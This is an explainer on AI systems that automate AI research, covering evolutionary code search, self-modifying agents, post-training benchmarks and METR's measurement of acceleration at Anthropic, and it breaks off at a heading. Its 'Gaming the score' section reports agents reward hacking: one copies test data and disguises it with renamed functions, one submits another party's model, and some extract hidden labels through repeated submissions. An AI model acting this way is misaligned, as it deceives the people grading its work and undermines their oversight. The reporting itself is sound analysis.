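A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had begun to use the system regularly in designing its AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep ready for quick access, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. This gain was far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because experts had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient. Google DeepMind gave no new figures for its data centers or for Gemini's training.

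Outsiders can't check Google's own measurements of its savings, but they can check whether the method works on public problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that uses the same kind of method and equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. An agent is also a program, so it could work on its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very strict version of this idea in *Gödel Machines*. His machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal. It rewrites part of its code only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite will serve the goal better than continuing to search for an alternative. If the axioms are right, every change is certain to be worthwhile.

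Nobody has axioms like these for a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new tool for running tests, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the underlying model was trained. It is impossible to prove which will happen, so their system tries each change and measures the result.

The system begins with a single agent, made up of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those that scored well and have few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at test problems, chooses a feature to add and rewrites its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping these lower-scoring versions matters because some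 of the best agents descended from them.

The best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On the full set of Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored higher, 38%, on the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used during its search, because picking the top scorer from many versions partly selects for luck. The 50% on SWE-bench may be a little high for the same reason.

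Other tests in the paper are harder to explain by luck. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had never used. The original agent then solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5%. They also ran a version of the search in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This result is some evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because the agents that were better at coding also seem to have been better at improving agents.

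The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved only the program around the language model, not the model itself. For instance, they had the program view files a few lines at a time, or make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. A run took about two weeks. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified have since passed 80%, largely because companies have trained better models.

It also couldn't change the rules by which it selected agents. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a different rule and scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

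### Language models that design model architectures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, worked on the same problem as Zoph and Le, but let language models write unrestricted code for one component. Their system, ASI-Arch, designs forms of linear attention. In an ordinary Transformer, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of relating its words to one another. Linear attention only doubles that work, but usually lowers quality somewhat.

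One language model proposes a design and writes the code, with access to summaries of about 100 research papers. A second agent trains the network and repairs bugs, and a third analyses the results for the next attempt. Each design gets the score

fitness = (*S*(improvement in training error) + *S*(improvement in test scores) + judge's mark) / 3

where *S* is an S-shaped function that stops one extreme result from dominating. The judge is another language model, which marks the design for qualities such as elegance and novelty.

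ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, a linear attention model designed by people. The researchers tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, still far smaller than frontier models. The best of the five averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, 0.97 points more than DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by only 0.34 points.

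Several results give reason to doubt that this is a real advance. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that guided the search but only 0.25 points on the six new ones, which suggests that the search partly fitted the designs to the tests it used. One of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2. Gated DeltaNet, which people developed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison, so differences of less than a point may be weak evidence of which design is better.

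The new designs also process 18% to 32% less text per second than DeltaNet in training, and they need at least 40% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text, but in the same amount of time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text than the new designs. This could cancel out the gain, since the purpose of linear attention is to save computation.

ASI-Arch also automatically discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network must have had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This was a sensible precaution, but it would have discarded a real improvement of that size as well.

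Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. It traced 49% of the ideas in the 105 best designs to the human research papers, 45% to the system's own earlier experiments and 7% to neither. The system also turned what it had learned into general design rules and applied them to three other human-designed models, which gained between 0.14 and 2.05 points. Xu and colleagues later reran the search twice, on a smaller scale and with a different language model, and the two reruns produced scores similar to each other. They released their code, but no outside group appears to have published a replication.

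*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced two frameworks, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, in which agents design whole foundation models rather than single components. These models depart from the standard Transformer.

### An autonomous training recipe

Shi, He and colleagues (2026) automated many of the choices besides architecture that go into a new model, as described in *A-Evolve-Training*. Their system, built at Amazon, handles post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model further for particular kinds of task. They entered it in a public contest run by the chip company NVIDIA, in which everyone started with the same 30-billion-parameter model and tried to make it better at logic puzzles.

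In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same code, which people had written and checked. One agent reran the original recipe to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the training data or method. Each agent ran its own training and fixed its own bugs. Another agent then read the results and planned the next round. Nobody intervened between the start and the final submission.

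| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the contest's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on June 1, 2026. This result is stronger than ASI-Arch's because the model was more than 20 times as large and the system competed against people who were trying to win.

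In the third round, the agents found that the model was weak at puzzles with equations and trained it on more of them. The internal score jumped, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then changed its plan and told the next agents not to trust the internal score, after which the leaderboard score rose slightly. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That seems too generous, because people had given the planning agent permanent rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and a gap between the two scores as a warning sign. The system applied those rules well, but it didn't have to work out which score to believe. Salvaggio's objection that something must replace a signal when it stops being useful still applies, because people had supplied the replacement in advance.

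The leaderboard score isn't a fully independent test either, since the system saw it after every round and used it to plan the next. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once and describe it as unreplicated. The system has also completed post-training of models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human entries at those sizes to compare it with.

### What people still decided

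The systems differ widely in how much they could change, but in every case people chose the goal and the measure of success.

| System | What the AI could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | size, number and connections of filters | the list of options, the pictures, the accuracy measure |
| AlphaEvolve | the code of a given program | the problem, the starting program, the evaluator |
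| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools and way of working | the language model, the benchmarks, the selection rules |
| ASI-Arch | the code of one component | the kind of component, the training data, the fitness formula |
| A-Evolve-Training | training data, training method, plan for the next round | the base model, the starting code, the planner's rules, the contest |

The middle column has grown since 2016, from a short list of filter sizes to almost any code. The right-hand column has changed less, and filling it in can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. People also designed the systems. Shi and colleagues first built a team of specialized agents that passed work to one another, like a human research group, but it failed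 and they had to replace it.

Most of the five systems improved a component rather than producing a whole successor, and none made all the choices of architecture, data and training method that go into a new language model. A-Evolve-Training came closest, but it started from a model that NVIDIA had already designed and pretrained.

Most of these systems also did not use what they designed to make further improvements. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to design models far too small to design anything themselves, and Zoph and Le used the networks their controller designed to sort pictures and process text, not to design other networks. Only AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved something that they then used to make further improvements. AlphaEvolve reportedly cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was much larger, but it came from giving an unchanged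 language model better tools.

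## AI agents given AI research to do

A-Evolve-Training followed a research procedure that people had designed for it. Other researchers have given general-purpose agents, of the kind that write software, a research task and a budget, and compared the results with what people achieve. In some of these tasks, the agent decides only how to write the code. At the other extreme, it gets a research question and must write a paper. Agents generally do better when people have made more of the decisions in advance.

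### A fixed goal and a fixed score

RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early test of this kind. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), it gives agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, and a program scores the results. METR later included RE-Bench in the tasks it used to measure agents' time horizons. The length of the time limit can change who wins, because an agent can try dozens of versions in the first hour and then run out of ideas, while a person may spend that hour reading the code and improve steadily afterwards.

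Anthropic gives each new model a narrower task, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against treating the multiple as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Like-for-like comparisons are more informative. Claude's result improved about seventeenfold in a year and passed what a person can do in a working day. Anthropic doesn't report how much faster a person can make the code in a month.

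*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) left more to the agent, which had to find its own training data and write its own code. In each run, the agent got one of four small pretrained models, one of seven tests to improve the model on, a single graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. The rules forbade training on the test's questions or submitting a different model.

The overall score is a weighted average, in which

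weight of a test ∝ 1 / (official model's score − untrained model's score)

The official model is the version post-trained by its maker. Official models score 27.5 points higher than models without post-training on competition mathematics and 83.5 points higher on function calling, which means writing correct commands to other programs. A point gained in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as one gained in function calling.

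The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official models scored 51.1%. The gain overstates what the agent achieved, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. They score 18.1% if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so ten hours of training added about five points over a better prompt.

On some narrow targets, models trained by the agents did better than the official versions. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had to train the model for only one test, while Google was making a general-purpose assistant. But the agent also had only ten processor-hours, and official post-training takes thousands.

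The agents were free to choose a method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents ever added reinforcement learning. Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing after the fifth hour, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the tenth.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, which averages 4.5% without training. These results aren't directly comparable with the four-model averages above.

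| Test | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Claude Opus 4.8's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 84.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% |
| School arithmetic | 82.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% |
| Short programs | 70.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% |
| Creative writing | 49.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3% | 30.5% | 27.7% |
| Health advice | 29.6% | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 26.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
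| Weighted average | 44.8% | 36.5% | 30.8% |

The models GPT-5.6 Sol produced had a weighted average score about four-fifths of the way from the untrained model's to the official model's. However, it had to produce a separate model for each test, while the official scores all come from one model.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several groups have raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving agents a more structured routine. One such system organises the different ways of preparing the training data in a tree and records which ones worked. RSI-Dojo itself supplies practice tasks that developers can use to train a model to get better at post-training other models.

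### A fixed problem and an open method

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported the experiment in which Anthropic let agents work on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this situation, a weak language model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the student much better than its teacher. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The measure of success was

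gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that recovers 23% of the gap is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% is right 79.4% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, which Anthropic puts at $22 per agent-hour.

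The agents had several advantages. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also build on the researchers' code. They could submit answers to the scoring program any number of times, so part of the 97% probably comes from picking lucky runs.

The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code. They then used Anthropic's production training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could be noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents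 worked with.

People also influenced the search by giving each agent a different broad direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents concentrated on a few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But in preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents left to organise their own work. This seems to conflict with the gains from structured routines on PostTrainBench, so it is unclear how much structure agents need.

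In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting model was then given three to five safety tests.

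For each test, the scoring program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

The best method for each fault closed between 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). Each of these methods also improved the score on a safety test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study provided, though these models were still far smaller than frontier ones.

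Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. When agents can make many attempts and a program scores them, starting from an expert's idea seems to help little.

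In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, with people still choosing the goal. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it optimised for the same audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

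### Gaming the score

An agent that works towards a fixed score can sometimes raise it without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' code for this, and it flagged 23 uses of forbidden training data or models in one group of agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. Another agent, running Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly to train its model and then submitted the finished version from the model's maker instead.

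Some violations look more like mistakes. The function-calling test is available online in a file labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it. In another run, the same model wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so more than four hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so the 89% on function calling should be genuine if their checker caught every violation.

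The agents in the April study found subtler tricks. One was to submit a set of answers, change a single answer, and submit the set again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct, so the agents could extract the hidden labels one at a time. On the coding task, the agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the weak teacher and the strong student unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

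Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. An AI monitor found the cases, so it may have missed some. Anyone who uses agents for real research has to notice when a gain is false, and a test that rewards only the score can't show whether an agent would notice on its own.

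### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure one form of research judgement, the choice of what to do next. In sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude had investigated problems such as a training run that kept crashing, its staff found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. They showed models only the work up to each detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

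This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher's move had been weak. A chess player could likewise suggest a better move for most of a much stronger player's blunders. Anthropic acknowledges this selection effect and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong. In those cases, the models won only about 20% of the time.

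If the 64% and 20% figures are accurate, a model would choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of moments were detours. If half were detours, it would choose better 42% of the time. The real share is unknown. Hindsight probably also widens the gap between the two figures, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have.

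The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments. It suggests that newer models are better at finding a better approach when a researcher is going wrong, which could make them good advisers before they can lead an investigation.

### Whole research papers

Some developers have tested agents by having them write whole papers, then submitting these to academic conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues cite the system AI Scientist-v2, which wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the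 successes.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

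The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline and to ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could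 work. One of the authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly.

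Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the faults they described are basic. The larger uncertainty is how long the result will hold, because companies have since released stronger models.

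### How much judgement does AI research need?

Wen and colleagues question whether AI research needs taste. If taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, a large and varied set of attempts might replace it. Their results support this for experiments where each training run took less than two hours. But it isn't possible to try 150 versions of a frontier model, so someone has to decide which results from small experiments to trust. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score.

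AI reviewers might help to train better judgement in agents. They correctly rated the agents' papers as not good enough, so developers could perhaps reward agents for writing papers that the reviewers accept. But the reviewers were given only bad papers in this experiment, and they may reject almost everything.

The evidence that agents are weak at choosing research questions is less direct, because people chose the problem in all of these tests. Anthropic says its researchers are still better at deciding which problems matter, but it describes no test of this impression. Kirgis and colleagues observed a weakness at a later stage, when an agent has results and must decide whether they answer the question.

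## Measurements inside AI companies

Outsiders can test a finished model, but only the company that built it knows how its staff did the work and how much AI helped them. Several companies publish figures on this:

| Figure | Company and date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| over 25% | Google, October 2024 | share of new code that AI generated and engineers then accepted |
| over 80% | Anthropic, May 2026 | share of merged code that Claude wrote |
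| 8 times | Anthropic, April to June 2026 | code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| 4 times | Anthropic, March 2026 | median staff estimate of their own output with AI, compared with none |
| 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 | share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |

None of these figures measures acceleration, the factor by which a company's overall rate of capability progress has risen. The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much faster the work went. If a programmer used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of them, Claude's share is 80% but total output is still 100 lines a day.

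The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output suggests that most of Claude's code adds to what people write instead of replacing it. If total output is eight times as large and Claude writes between 80% and 90% of it, people still write between 0.8 and 1.6 times as much code as they did before 2025. Some of the extra code is probably work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, he found that researchers' uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in all of the several standard economic models he applied. He presents this as his own opinion, which some of his colleagues don't share, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. The assumption about conciseness is doubtful, since the agents' code in SlopCodeBench was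 more than twice as verbose as people's. Demirer and colleagues' estimates for autocomplete also suggest a smaller effect, because they imply that even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

The 26% figure is closer to measuring the forecast's second step, designing AI, because it covers research as well as code. It was under 1% in February 2026. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. That 26% could also be the easiest part of the work.

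In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a "research intern." The claim is about which tasks a system can do under human direction, and it could be true even if OpenAI's progress has not sped up.

### What staff estimates mean

Anthropic wrote that it took its staff's fourfold productivity estimate seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what the estimate would mean if it were literally true. On one reading, Anthropic would be no worse off without any AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers an uplift of that size very unlikely.

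People's answers also depend on what the survey asks. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both claims can be true if some of the extra work is worth little.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence for this because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially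 long before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of Anthropic's evidence was not public. METR needed to see more of it to measure acceleration directly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

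METR got that access later in the year. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published the results on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers took part.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in his newsletter, thezvi. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code and pull requests, and spending on agents. They also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

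METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, a steady rate of progress appears as a straight line, so acceleration is the ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If they had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, they would now be gaining 19. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

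The public could not have made the same estimate, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7, published in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks released with it. METR's is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes that, based on only the released models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

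METR judges, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers the scatter in the scores but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR's researchers disagreed about the estimate, but most of those who worked on the project thought the pace had about doubled.

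The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which can be graded by a computer or against fixed criteria. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, attributes this view to the diminishing returns of research and the heavy dependence of progress on computing power. A company would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up much.

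### How robust is the doubling?

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version gave a factor of about two. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one odd model or test, but they can't remove a problem that all the versions share.

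The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that part of the gain may be a one-off jump, because Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models, and a larger run usually brings such a jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19 the next year, 5 of them from the jump. The underlying rate would then be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's estimate from the real scores is also 1.4 times.

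METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because the timing of one large run can steepen a trend line fitted to a short period even if computing power grows no faster over several years. The later unreleased models should eventually settle the question, since their scores should go back to rising at the old rate if the jump was a one-off.

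Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check that evidence.

The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's progress with that of other developers instead of with Anthropic's own past progress. Anthropic may have been catching up. A company that starts behind can copy methods its rivals have shown to work, and will improve faster than they do for a while. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Rivals may also have tuned their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were.

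Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the result with public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, who cites them, notes that their analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI.

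Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini revenue, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it, which can happen even if no company's growth accelerates.

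### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without the added help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

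METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it has lasted a year. METR thinks such causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

The timing also fits, since the slope changes at about the time Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. This is weak evidence by itself because many things changed at Anthropic that autumn. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

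The interviews suggest that AI might be helping by letting researchers try more ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Wen and colleagues' agents similarly made up for a lack of research taste by making many attempts. At Anthropic, though, a person still chose the ten ideas, or at least judged which of them had worked.

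Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people. In an Associated Press account carried by KSL, METR says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured is therefore recursive self-improvement with people still taking part. This is consistent with the claim that Claude leads 26% of the work, because that work has human supervisors and may lie outside the most important parts of training.

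METR also looked for limits on algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of these would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the limits changed several times as new information arrived, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible limits. METR was free to publish its general conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and indicate which findings depended on that evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

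Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

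His argument is reasonable for a training method that rivals could copy, but less convincing for figures such as the share of tasks that agents complete, which OpenAI publishes. Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold such evidence while announcing that AI is about to double the pace of progress.

Mother Jones reports another criticism, that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it. So although publishing all the evidence would have let others check the work, it might not have ended the disagreement.

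### How twelve times the output can double the pace

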